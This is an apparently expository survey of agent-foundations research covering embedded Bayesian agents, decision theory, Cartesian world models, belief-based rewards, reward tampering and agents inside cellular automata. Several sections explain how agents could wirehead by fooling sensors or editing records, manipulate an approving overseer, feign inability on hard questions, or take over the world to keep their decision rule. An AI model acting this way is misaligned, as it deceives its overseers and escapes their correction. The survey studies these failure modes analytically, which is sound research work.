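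Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, connect the two sets of beliefs. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" hold beliefs about universes and update them on both actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does. In the simplest case, a universe consists of a policy π for the agent and an environment ν, which may contain other agents. The degree of "functional similarity" between the two is

S = log [ w(λ) ÷ (w(π) · w(ν)) ],

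where w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy and with that environment. S is zero if the agent considers π and ν independent, and positive if each makes the other more likely. If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Agents may resemble one another because they share an origin, like two AI systems built from the same base model, or because they found similar solutions to the same task. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads an agent to expect such resemblance. A description of a universe in which two players run the same program needs to specify that program only once, so it is shorter than a description of a universe with two unrelated programs of similar length. They prove that Solomonoff's starting weights always connect policies with environments, whatever programming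 language sets the weights, and that some policy-environment pairs have arbitrarily high S.

A copy is more likely than any one unrelated program of similar length, but there are many unrelated programs, and their combined probability can match or exceed the copy's. So the agent need not start out nearly certain of meeting a copy.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a possible copy

Suppose two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they receive 3 each, and if both defect, they receive 1 each. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. One of the players, the agent, believes there is a 60% chance that the other player runs the same program and so makes the same choice. Otherwise, the other player has a 50% chance of cooperating.

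If the agent also gives itself an even chance of cooperating, its beliefs about the two choices are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Given that the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Given that it defects, the probability is 0.2. An agent with independent beliefs uses 0.5 in both cases. The options are therefore worth:

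| Beliefs | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |
| Independent | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 |

Both agents expect the other player to cooperate half the time, and they disagree only about whether their own choice is evidence about the other player's. With coupled beliefs, cooperation is better whenever the chance that both players run the same program is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the agent is certain it faces a copy, the problem is the "twin prisoner's dilemma", where cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1.

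Agents that aren't told whether they are copies of each other can infer it from their moves. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which makes cooperation better once the probability of a copy passes one half. Suppose each agent starts at 20% and both defect in the first three rounds. If an unrelated player would have defected in all three with probability 0.2, the odds in favour of a copy are then 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.2, a probability of 56%. Both agents switch to cooperation in round four and keep cooperating. If unrelated players are very likely to defect forever, matching defections are weak evidence of a copy, and the agents may never switch.

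### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium tests each strategy by changing it while the others stay fixed. Under this test, two copies that cooperate are not in equilibrium, because either would gain by defecting alone. Meulemans and colleagues define equilibria for agents that don't assume the others would stay fixed. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", two conditions hold:

- Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including what its actions tell it about the others.
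- Those beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens.

Agents can satisfy both conditions and still disagree about what would have happened if they had acted differently. An "embedded equilibrium" rules out this disagreement by requiring all agents to judge such cases using the same set of possible universes. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium if the copies match in every universe in the set. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, for a set of universes in which the other players' policies don't vary with the agent's.

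The main convergence theorem covers repeated games in which the agents see every move and know their own payoffs. The theorem assumes that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible action positive probability. Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents are within ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium, with probability greater than 1 − ε. Being within ε means that their beliefs about the rest of the game are within ε of the truth. If all the agents start with the same beliefs, their behavior also comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

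The theorem guarantees accurate predictions, but this puts little limit on how agents act when they also have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this case, for any environment and any policies that don't randomize, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent that believes any departure from its routine would be catastrophic has no reason to depart from it, so it never observes anything that contradicts the belief.

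### A mirror in the world

An ordinary agent can also learn to cooperate with a copy of itself if its model of the world includes the hypothesis that the environment copies its action and returns it as the other player's move. When Meulemans and colleagues give an agent this hypothesis with 60% of the weight, it also values cooperation at 2.4 and defection at 1.8. More generally, they point out that an ordinary agent certain of the single environment ρ(e | h, a) would make the same choices as an agent with beliefs about universes. Enlarging the model of the world therefore works as well for choosing actions as holding such beliefs.

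The mirror hypothesis is false, however, because the agent's move doesn't cause the other player's. Suppose an engineer rewires one of two copies so that it defects whatever its program selects. The mirror hypothesis predicts that the other copy will defect too, and the shared-program hypothesis that it will act as before. To predict correctly, the modeller has to represent the program that selects the action separately from the action. Simplicity also gives the agent a reason to expect shared programs, whereas a designer would have to add the mirror hypothesis by hand. And if an agent explores by sampling hypotheses, as in Thompson sampling, its exploration depends on whether it holds many hypotheses or has merged them into one.

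### Whether one's own choice is evidence

Causal decision theorists don't count "if I cooperate, the other player probably will too" as a reason to cooperate, because the other player's move doesn't depend causally on the agent's. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. A causal agent with the beliefs in the table above keeps the other player's chance of cooperating at 0.5, so it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, as if it believed the two moves were independent. David Lewis, who defended the causal rule, argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem.

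Meulemans and colleagues reply that treating an action as an intervention makes sense only for an agent outside the system it is modelling. An embedded agent's decision is one more event in the universe, and nothing outside the universe sets it. Ignoring what the decision reveals would then discard information. They also prefer ordinary conditional probabilities on practical grounds, because today's large predictive models estimate these and can't easily represent interventions.

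If being part of the universe were enough to justify the evidential rule, as the first reply claims, it would also justify refusing to pet the kitten. The agent in that case is part of its universe too, and its choice is also evidence about a hidden fact, yet most people think it should pet the kitten. The causal agent doesn't have to discard information either. It can accept coupled beliefs, update them on its past actions, and predict the other player as accurately as anyone, while still using interventions to choose.

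If both players run the same program, changing it would change both moves, as in Newcomb's problem, but no change of program would remove the parasite. Functional decision theory relies on this difference. Meulemans and colleagues object that nobody has precisely defined the theory's "logical counterfactuals", statements about what would follow if a program had a different output. They present their agents as a way to get similar cooperation from Bayes' rule alone. Their agents do cooperate with copies of themselves, but an agent that follows the same rule and can't observe its own urges will still refuse the kitten.

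### Five dollars or ten

The other objection is that an agent may predict itself too well. In the "five-and-ten problem", an agent that wants money can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain it will take the five, it runs into Emmy's division by zero when it evaluates the ten. An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. A false premise implies anything, so if the agent will take the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. Demski and Garrabrant describe how an agent that looks for proofs about its own choice can prove this statement and take the five because of it, which makes the premise false.

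Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division by zero as Everitt and colleagues did, by giving every action some probability. They call this a "grain of uncertainty", and a single universe in which the agent acts at random is enough to provide it. The expected value of the ten is then always defined, but it may still be wrong. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it will take the five. The ten is counterfeit in universes that account for three-quarters of the remaining 0.1%, and genuine in all others. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and the world would value the ten at about $9.99. With coupled beliefs, taking the ten is evidence that it is counterfeit, so the agent values it at 0.25 × 10 = $2.50 and takes the five. It never examines the ten and keeps taking fives, as it predicted.

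Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that coupling can make such traps worse, because an agent may take its own departure from routine as evidence that it is in a bad universe. Thompson sampling might free an agent from the trap, but random exploration can also damage the agent, and nobody has yet adapted the method to agents with coupled beliefs.

A learning agent may also become certain of its action in the long run. Meulemans and colleagues then define the values of actions it never takes as limits, letting the agent's uncertainty shrink to zero. Suppose two copies both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the chance that the other player defects if the agent does remains 1, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 3. Now suppose instead that, with probability ε, the agent defects while the other player cooperates. In the limit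 both players again always cooperate, but defecting is worth 5. The agents act the same way in both limits, so no observation can show which limit is right. The kitten problem had the same weakness, because the value of an action the agent never takes depended on how the agent might take it by mistake.

### What remains uncomputable

No computer can run any of these agents exactly. A program can produce better and better approximations of an agent with a reflective oracle, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is more than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. But a good approximation can take arbitrarily long, and the theory doesn't cover an agent that has to decide how long to think.

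Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the "reflective universal inductor". It answers queries about a single mixture of predictions from programs that can query that same mixture. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that run forever. However, all agents must start with the same weights, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action. Such agents can plan only approximately and only a finite number of steps ahead.

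Whichever device is used, all the agents have to share it. Their predictions about one another agree partly because the device's answers were made consistent in advance. Two AI systems from different companies would have no such shared device. Meulemans and colleagues compare their agents to neural networks that learn to predict both their own outputs and what they observe, but they expect that any practical system would lack a grain of truth. How much of the theory would still hold without one is an open question.

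## Goals about the world, the sensors and the agent itself

The reward function R(s, a) of a POMDP can pay an agent only for states of the world and for actions. But an agent could also want to see a certain image, or want its own memory to hold a certain entry. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger set out these possibilities in a 2021 post, *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*. They take a POMDP, remove the reward function and the discount factor, and add internal states for the agent. The result, a "Cartesian world model", has seven parts. Five come from the POMDP: the world states S, the actions A, the observations O, the transition probabilities, which Xu and Hubinger call "execute", and the observation probabilities, which they call "observe". The other two describe the agent:

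- Z, the internal states the agent can be in.
- orient, which gives the probabilities of the agent's next internal state, given its present one and the new observation.

Another map, decide, assigns an action to each internal state z. It belongs to the agent, so it isn't one of the seven parts. At each step the agent takes the action decide(z), execute updates the environment, observe gives the agent an observation, and orient updates the agent's internal state.

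A separate utility function U describes what the agent wants. It can depend on any of the four kinds of variable, and on time, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of U over all steps. Xu and Hubinger give examples of each type of goal:

| Goal about | Example |
|---|---|
| The environment | A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible |
| Observations | A video game player that values seeing a high score |
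| Internal states | "Happiness bot", which cares only about being happy |
| Actions | "Twitch-bot", which just wants to twitch |

Some goals combine several types. For example, a question-answering system's goal concerns both its actions and its internal state, because the value of an answer depends on the question the system has read.

### Three ways to a clean room

Suppose a robot has to clean a room, and success is worth 10. Cleaning costs 3. The robot can also hang a picture of a clean room in front of its own camera, which costs 1, or change the entry for the room in its own record from "dirty" to "clean", which costs 0.5. Unless it edits the record, it copies into it whatever the camera shows. The value of each action depends on what counts as success:

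| Action | The room is clean | The image shows a clean room | The record says "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hang the picture | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Edit the record | −0.5 | −0.5 | 9.5 |

A robot with a goal about the room cleans it, a robot with a goal about the image hangs the picture, and a robot with a goal about its record edits the record. If the last robot couldn't edit its record, it would hang the picture, because that also changes the record.

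Strictly speaking, the robot can't edit its record directly in this model, because the orient map takes the observation and the old internal state as inputs but not the action. An agent can change its internal state only by changing what it observes. But Xu and Hubinger also discuss agents that put wires in their own brains. To represent these agents, the model needs an orient map that also takes the action as an input, as the update rule φ does for agents with limited memory.

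### Putting the camera and the record into S

An ordinary reward function can express the goal about the room directly, and the goal about the image with little more work. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) notes that a reward for observations is trivial to recast as a reward for states. If seeing o is worth r(o), the planner can use the average,

R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P(o | s′, a) · r(o), with the sum over s′ and o,

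because the planner maximizes only expected reward. S has to include whether a picture is hanging in front of the camera, but that is a fact about the world anyway.

The record is harder to model because the state of the room and the camera doesn't determine what the robot has written down. The modeller has to add the record to S. An ordinary solver then correctly values editing at 9.5, so the enlarged world state is enough to choose among these three actions.

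However, the solver treats the record as just another object in the room, when the robot actually bases its actions on it. Suppose the robot's goal is a clean room, and someone offers it 1.5 to write "clean" in its record before it starts. Writing still costs 0.5. The solver recommends taking the offer and then cleaning, for a total of 8, because it assumes the robot can still tell from its full history that the room is dirty. A robot that relies on its record would take the offer, read "clean" and stop, for a total of 1. It would do better to refuse the offer and clean the room, for a total of 7.

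The enlarged state also hides which actions count as cheating. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that whether an agent is tampering with its reward function depends on which part of the environment someone interprets as the reward function, and a standard Markov decision process doesn't specify this. The observation probabilities don't show whether a camera has been tampered with either. Putting a picture in front of the camera leaves its relation to the full state of the world unchanged, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The picture changes the relation between the image and the dirt on the floor, but a modeller can describe that change only after singling out the dirt as the feature that matters.

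### How much a POMDP leaves out

Xu and Hubinger show how to turn any POMDP into a Cartesian world model. They let Z be the set of all probability distributions over S, let orient be Bayes' rule, and let U be the discounted reward. The same agent is then optimal in both models.

Xu and Hubinger also argue that the reverse is not always possible. An agent in a POMDP acts on its belief, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs, whereas an agent in a Cartesian world model may have only a few internal states. If the two agents must have the same kind of internal state, no POMDP matches such a model. They admit that this is "basically a technicality" and suggest a looser comparison, in which each internal state would correspond to a group of beliefs.

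But that correspondence can fail when an agent forgets earlier observations. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard one growl on the left should believe with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there, and so should an agent that has heard left, left and then right. If the agent remembers only the latest growl, its internal state differs between the two cases, although the belief is the same. No grouping of the beliefs in this POMDP therefore reproduces its internal states. The modeller would have to add the same restriction as for other forgetful agents, that the action depends only on z.

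*Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work*, a 2023 overview, calls the post "weirdly clarifying", though not groundbreaking. This seems fair, since the classification of goals is more useful than the formal comparison.

### Agents that value their own decision rule

The goals so far concern things that happen. Xu and Hubinger also define "structural" agents, whose goals concern the maps. Let C be a Cartesian world model, and let C + decide be the same model with a decision rule added as an eighth part. A structural agent gives a utility to this whole object. It adopts the rule

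decide* = argmax U(C + decide), taken over all rules that assign an action to each internal state,

and then does whatever decide* prescribes for its present state.

If the robot's record has two possible entries, and the robot can clean, hang the picture, edit the record or wait, there are 4² = 16 rules that assign an action to each entry. If the robot values only the rule "clean if the entry is 'dirty', otherwise wait", it has no reason to hang the picture or edit the record, because the rule never calls for either.

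Xu and Hubinger apply the idea to an AI system that seeks a human overseer's approval. If the system picks the action with the highest approval, it has a reason to manipulate the overseer, for example by persuading them that it is conscious and deserves reward. It has less reason to do this if it instead picks the decision rule with the highest approval, because an overseer would not approve of a rule that openly includes manipulation, but it might still pick a rule that only looks safe.

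A structural agent behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about the present step and gets a utility of 1 for taking the action decide*(z) and 0 for any other. An agent that values a rule but chooses its actions by their consequences is much more dangerous, because it has a reason to stop anyone from changing the rule. Xu and Hubinger think that if such an agent looks ahead, it will take over the world to prevent such a change.

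Even a purely structural agent may have a reason to deceive people. To score a rule by its average performance, the agent has to weight the situations it might face, and the rule itself affects which situations those are. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of easy questions well and 60% of hard ones. If half of the questions are hard, it averages 77.5%. It can raise that average to 95% by pretending it can't answer hard questions until people stop asking them.

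### What behaviour shows about goals

Someone who sees the robot clean the room learns little about its goal. A robot that cares about the camera image also cleans if it strongly dislikes the sight of its own arm hanging a picture to fool the camera. A robot that cares about its record cleans if it strongly dislikes the entry "I edited this". A robot that hasn't discovered it can fool its camera will clean the room whether it cares about the room or the image.

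Xu and Hubinger suggest choosing the simplest goal that fits the behaviour. This favours the goal about the room, because the other two need special penalties. But there isn't always a single simplest goal. A thermostat's internal state corresponds exactly to its sensor reading, so a goal about one is as simple as a goal about the other.

They do think behaviour can sometimes rule out a type of goal. Suppose the whole environment is one switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone. An agent that prefers one position would leave the switch there. If an optimal agent flips it at every step, they conclude, its goal can't be only about the environment.

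A commenter objected that if every outcome has zero utility, all behaviour is optimal, including constant flipping. The commenter added that one could learn more from the full set of policies the agent considers optimal. For instance, an agent that prefers "on" in one internal state and "off" in another can't have a goal about the environment alone. The reply accepted the objection but proposed an extra assumption, that no two courses of events have the same utility. That seems plausible for a complicated goal in a very simple world.

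This assumption still isn't enough, because Xu and Hubinger allow utility to depend on time. An agent that wants the switch on at even steps and off at odd steps will flip it at every step, even though its goal is entirely about the environment. The argument also has to assume that the agent's preferences stay the same from step to step.

### Rewards for knowing

An agent's goal may also be to know something. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), consider the task of finding out where a hidden object is. An agent can succeed without ever seeing the object, by looking everywhere else. The object doesn't move during the search, so a reward based on its position can't show when the agent has succeeded. Under the formula for expected reward, Σ b(s) R(s, a), if being certain of "left" and being certain of "right" each earn a reward of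 1, then even odds earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as certainty.

One solution is to include the whole history in the state, but Araya-López and colleagues reject this because it leads to a "combinatorial explosion". They instead define a ρPOMDP, in which the reward ρ(b, a) can be any function of the belief and the action. For example,

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

is zero when all states are equally likely and highest when the agent is certain. With four hiding places, it rises from 0 to 0.42, then 1, then 2 bits as the agent finds one, two and three of them empty. They prove that if ρ is convex, as this one is, the value function is convex too, so existing solvers need only limited changes.

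Adding actions to an ordinary POMDP can often achieve the same effect. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) studies models in which the agent guesses the state and receives a reward for a correct guess. If that reward is 1 in the tiger problem, the expected reward for guessing is 0.5 at the start, 0.85 after one growl and 0.97 after two matching growls. The paper proves that such models are equivalent to ρPOMDPs in which ρ is convex and made of flat pieces. Enough flat pieces can approximate a smooth ρ, such as the one above.

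The two methods agree only while the agent's beliefs are correct. An agent in the tiger problem that can edit its own belief could make itself certain that the tiger is on the left. This would raise ρ to its maximum of 1 bit, because ρ depends only on the agent's state. But the agent's guess would still be right only half the time, and a reward for guesses depends on where the tiger is.

Some agents might also prefer not to know something, like a reader who doesn't want to hear how a novel ends. Adding guesses can't produce this preference, because free information never lowers the value of the best plan in an ordinary POMDP. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes more generally that some decision processes defined on beliefs don't yield the optimal policy of any POMDP.

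Designers can also use a reward for knowing to help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) adds the expected gain in information to the ordinary reward. It derives a fixed weight of 1 for this bonus from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as forms of statistical inference. On an 8 × 8 grid, the agent succeeded 66.5% of the time, against 2.5% for a planner without the bonus. The weight is partly arbitrary, because multiplying all rewards by ten would change this agent's choices but not an ordinary planner's. In three of five test problems, a weight of 0.5 earned the most reward.

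### Tampering with the reward

Hanging the picture and editing the record are examples of what researchers call wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from other reward hacking, in which the reward function works as designed but the designers chose a poor measure. A better measure can solve that problem, but preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent can't control its reward signal.

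Experiments don't always show whether an agent's goal is about the world or about its reward signal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of small test worlds for text-based agents. Directly optimizing the observed reward reliably raised that reward, but didn't improve a hidden measure of safety and sometimes made it worse. This result doesn't show whether the agents had a goal about the signal.

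Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams, graphs in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step is

R = θ₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ₂ × (rocks in the goal area).

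The numbers θ₁ and θ₂ are stored in the grid itself, and each switches between 1 and −1 when the agent steps on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but at the start the function wrongly rewards rocks. A user in the grid corrects it if the agent visits. What happens depends on how the agent plans:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximizes the reward it will receive | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
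| It judges the future by its present reward function and expects later changes to affect its actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| It judges the future by its present reward function and ignores the effect of later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| It tries to learn what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

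The two agents in the middle rows correspond to the "realistic" and "ignorant" agents that face changes to their own code. The ignorant agent does better here because the change is a correction. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns the idea of judging the future by the present reward function into a practical learning method. The method reached optimal returns in tests where a rival approach often couldn't both avoid hacking and learn the best policy.

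These results assume that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

In another grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs the information, but that reason disappears if they use separate cameras.

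One remedy, proposed by Bill Hibbard, is to reward the agent's belief about the world instead of the camera image. The cleaning robot knows that it has hung a picture, so it still believes the room is dirty, and hanging the picture is worth −1. But if the robot judges an edit to itself by what it will believe afterward, the edit is still worth 9.5. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent predict its future beliefs with its present model of the world. According to that model, the room is still dirty after the edit, so editing is worth −0.5 and the robot cleans the room.

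The reward function also has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that the room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stayed the same, the robot would get more reward for believing the room was dirty.

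## A machine running inside a cellular automaton

A Cartesian world model includes a list of the agent's internal states, but a physical world has only physical states and laws. An observer has to work out which part of it is an agent and what that part believes, if anything.

Conway's Game of Life is a simple world in which to try this. Life is a cellular automaton, an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead, that all change at once by the same rule. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Nothing in the rule refers to agents, actions or observations. Yet some patterns in Life work as universal computers, so a Life grid can run any program, including one that plans.

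### A region that faces a POMDP

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, by Lewandowski and colleagues, defines a class of "universal-local" environments that includes Life. "Universal" means the world can run any program. "Local" means every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood of the cell.

Locality makes it possible to study one part of the grid by itself. After one step, the contents of a block of 10 × 10 cells depend only on those 100 cells and the 44 cells around them. After two steps they depend on 96 surrounding cells, and after three steps on 156, which is more than the block contains.

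An "embedded automaton" consists of three regions of the grid and two functions:

- an input region, with contents x
- an internal region, whose contents are the agent state z
- an output region, with contents y
- an update function, z′ = u(x, z)
- an output function, y = π(x, z).

The world's rule computes both functions, as in Orseau and Ring's account of an agent that its environment runs. One step of the automaton may take k steps of the world. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton faces a POMDP if, over those k steps, the internal region depends only on itself and the input region. The input region's contents are the observations, the output region's contents are the actions, and the automaton is a policy with memory.

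A dualistic model assumes this condition holds, but in Life it can fail. A "glider", a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid, might hit the internal region from a side where the automaton has no inputs. The collision could change the automaton's memory or program, and the result would no longer apply.

In the proof, the state of the POMDP is the whole grid, including the automaton. This makes the action redundant, because the present state of the grid already determines everything that happens next. Like the joint model of the reset-and-hold controller, this model is enough for prediction but not for planning. To work out what would happen under other actions, the modeller has to mark which cells are the automaton's outputs, overwrite them by hand and calculate how the rest of the grid would change.

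The conditions don't require the automaton to have goals or be good at anything. An automaton that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output meets them too.

### Why the agent is smaller than its world

The agent's internal region is finite and the grid is infinite, so the agent can never store a full copy of its world. An internal region of ten cells has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If its input stays constant, the region must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat the same cycle. It also can't count without limit, so it can't track the exact lead in the tiger problem however large the lead gets. The surrounding world, by contrast, can produce any sequence a program can generate.

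Adding cells raises the agent's memory limit but doesn't remove it. For the forgetful agents discussed earlier, the modeller chose a memory limit and imposed it. Here the agent must have some limit because it is a finite part of the world, although finding the best policy for a given limit is the same problem as before.

Lewandowski and colleagues mention two other consequences of embedding. An automaton needs some minimum number of cells, so it can't sense or change arbitrarily small details. It may also need several steps of the world for each of its own, so the world keeps changing while it computes. The standard model's assumption that thinking takes no time therefore fails, even if no penalty for thinking is added.

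The memory limit depends on fixing the internal region in advance. A program in Life could store data elsewhere on the grid and read it back through its inputs, like the cart that kept one bit of memory in its environment. Its total memory could then keep growing, though it would be finite at any moment.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues want to explain why an agent should keep learning. According to the "big world hypothesis", the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent does best by continuing to adapt instead of settling on one solution. They propose a measure of an agent's ability to keep adapting, called interactivity.

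Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that does so when given y. An automaton's behaviour is the record of its inputs and outputs. Its interactivity over the next T steps is

I = K(next T steps of behaviour) − K(next T steps of behaviour | past behaviour).

Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complicated but the past makes it predictable. For example, suppose an automaton with no inputs outputs one bit per step for the next 1,000 steps:

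| Future behaviour | K without the past | K given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Fair coin tosses | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | Near 0 |
| Repeats 1,000 random bits from its past | About 1,000 | Near 0 | About 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity is at most its capacity and at least some fraction of its capacity, give or take a constant. The upper limit holds because a program can reproduce the agent's behaviour by simulating the automaton. But the record also contains inputs, which the program could reproduce only by simulating the world as well, so the argument is most convincing for an agent that observes only itself.

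They also argue that an agent that seeks interactivity does worse if it stops learning. For automata, however, "stops learning" means that the internal state stops changing, which also rules out ordinary memory. The automaton in the last row of the table could be playing a stored recording in a loop. It scores about 1,000 although nothing that happens to it affects what it does. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and continual adaptation as speculative.

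### An agent that predicts its own actions

No program can compute K in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor that estimates its own future behaviour. Interactivity is then approximately

Σ [ (error of a frozen predictor)² − (error of a predictor that keeps learning)² ],

with the sum over the next few steps. The agent scores well if its behaviour would surprise the predictor as it is now but becomes predictable as the predictor learns. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero.

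In the experiments, the agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. There is no cellular automaton or external world. At each step, the agent simulates its next ten actions, calculates the score, adjusts its policy slightly to raise the score, and acts. It then updates the predictor, which is always linear.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of network for the policy. A deep linear network is a stack of layers that only multiply and add. A ReLU network also sets negative numbers to zero between layers, which lets it represent many more functions. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable pattern. The deep linear network sustained its interactivity by producing actions that resembled a constantly changing wave. A linear predictor could follow the wave briefly without further learning, but had to keep learning to follow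 it for longer. Widening the linear network helped slightly, while deepening it, up to four layers, helped a lot but caused larger oscillations.

One possible explanation is "loss of plasticity", in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn. Earlier research found that linear networks avoid this. The training method may also contribute. To adjust the policy, the program traces the effects of each change through all ten simulated actions, so a four-layer network behaves like one with 40 layers, which can make learning unstable. The linear predictor may also favour the linear policy, because each of that policy's actions is, apart from rescaling, a linear function of the previous one. The experiments don't separate these explanations, so they don't show that linear networks are better at continual learning in general.

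### From physical states to beliefs

To treat the pattern of live and dead cells in an internal region as a belief, we need to specify what it is about. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, use an "interpretation map" ψ, which gives a probability distribution ψ(s | z) over the states s of some world for each physical state z of a machine. An observer could invent such a map for any object, so they also require the attributed belief to change according to Bayes' rule when the machine's state changes.

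Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend this to machines that act. A machine in state z takes the action ω(z), receives an observation o and moves to a new state z′, possibly at random. The observer supplies a model κ(s′, o | s, a), which gives the probability of the next world state and observation. The map is consistent if

ψ(s′ | z′) = Σₛ κ(s′, o | s, ω(z)) ψ(s | z) ÷ P(o | z)

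for every move the machine can make. Here P(o | z) is the probability of o according to the model and the belief in state z. If that probability is zero, the condition allows any next state.

By their definition, a machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it has a map that meets two requirements:

- The map is consistent with the POMDP's transition and observation probabilities.
- In every state z, the action ω(z) is optimal for the belief ψ(s | z).

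The formula is the usual belief update, but here it serves as a test of the proposed map. A POMDP's belief state follows Bayes' rule by definition, but a physical machine can violate the rule, in which case the map is wrong.

The machine doesn't have to receive the POMDP's rewards, which exist only in the interpretation, and its beliefs don't have to be true. The condition concerns only how the machine works, so a machine moved to an unfamiliar world may keep reasoning consistently from a false model.

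### A machine with three states

Virgo and colleagues give an example of a three-state machine that draws conclusions but takes no actions. With actions added, a similar machine can solve an easy version of the tiger problem in which growls always come from the correct side:

| Machine state | Action | Next state after a growl on the left | Next state after a growl on the right | Belief that the tiger is on the left |
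|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Listen | B | C | 0.5 |
| B | Open right | A | A | 1 |
| C | Open left | A | A | 0 |

In state A, a growl on the left should raise the belief from 0.5 to 1, and the machine does move to B. After the machine opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the next sound is uninformative, so the belief should return to 0.5, and the machine does return to A. The actions are also optimal, since listening carries a much smaller expected penalty than guessing at even odds.

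Suppose a fault makes the machine stay in B whenever it opens the right-hand door and hears a sound on the left. State B would have to stand for a belief of 1 when the machine enters it from A, but 0.5 when it stays there after opening a door. No map can meet both requirements, so the faulty machine doesn't solve this POMDP.

The five-node plan graph for the original tiger problem passes the test, with beliefs of 0.5, 0.85, 0.15, 0.97 and 0.03, even though it isn't strictly an information state. It passes because Biehl and Virgo check only the actions the machine actually takes. But their definition covers only exact Bayesian updating, so a machine that rounds its probabilities may fail the test even if it always opens the right door.

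### One machine, several beliefs

A machine may pass the test under several maps. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts two kinds of input, say heads and tails. Under one interpretation, the machine is estimating the unknown bias of a coin and initially considers every bias equally likely. After 6 heads and 4 tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 7/12, or about 58%.

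Under another interpretation, the machine is certain that the coin lands on one side 75% of the time and is inferring which side. If there have been k more heads than tails, the probability it assigns to the coin favouring heads is 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ). After the same ten tosses this is 90%, which makes the chance of heads on the next toss 70%. Both interpretations satisfy Bayes' rule at every step, and nothing in the machine's workings decides between them. Virgo and colleagues suggest that facts outside the machine might, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for.

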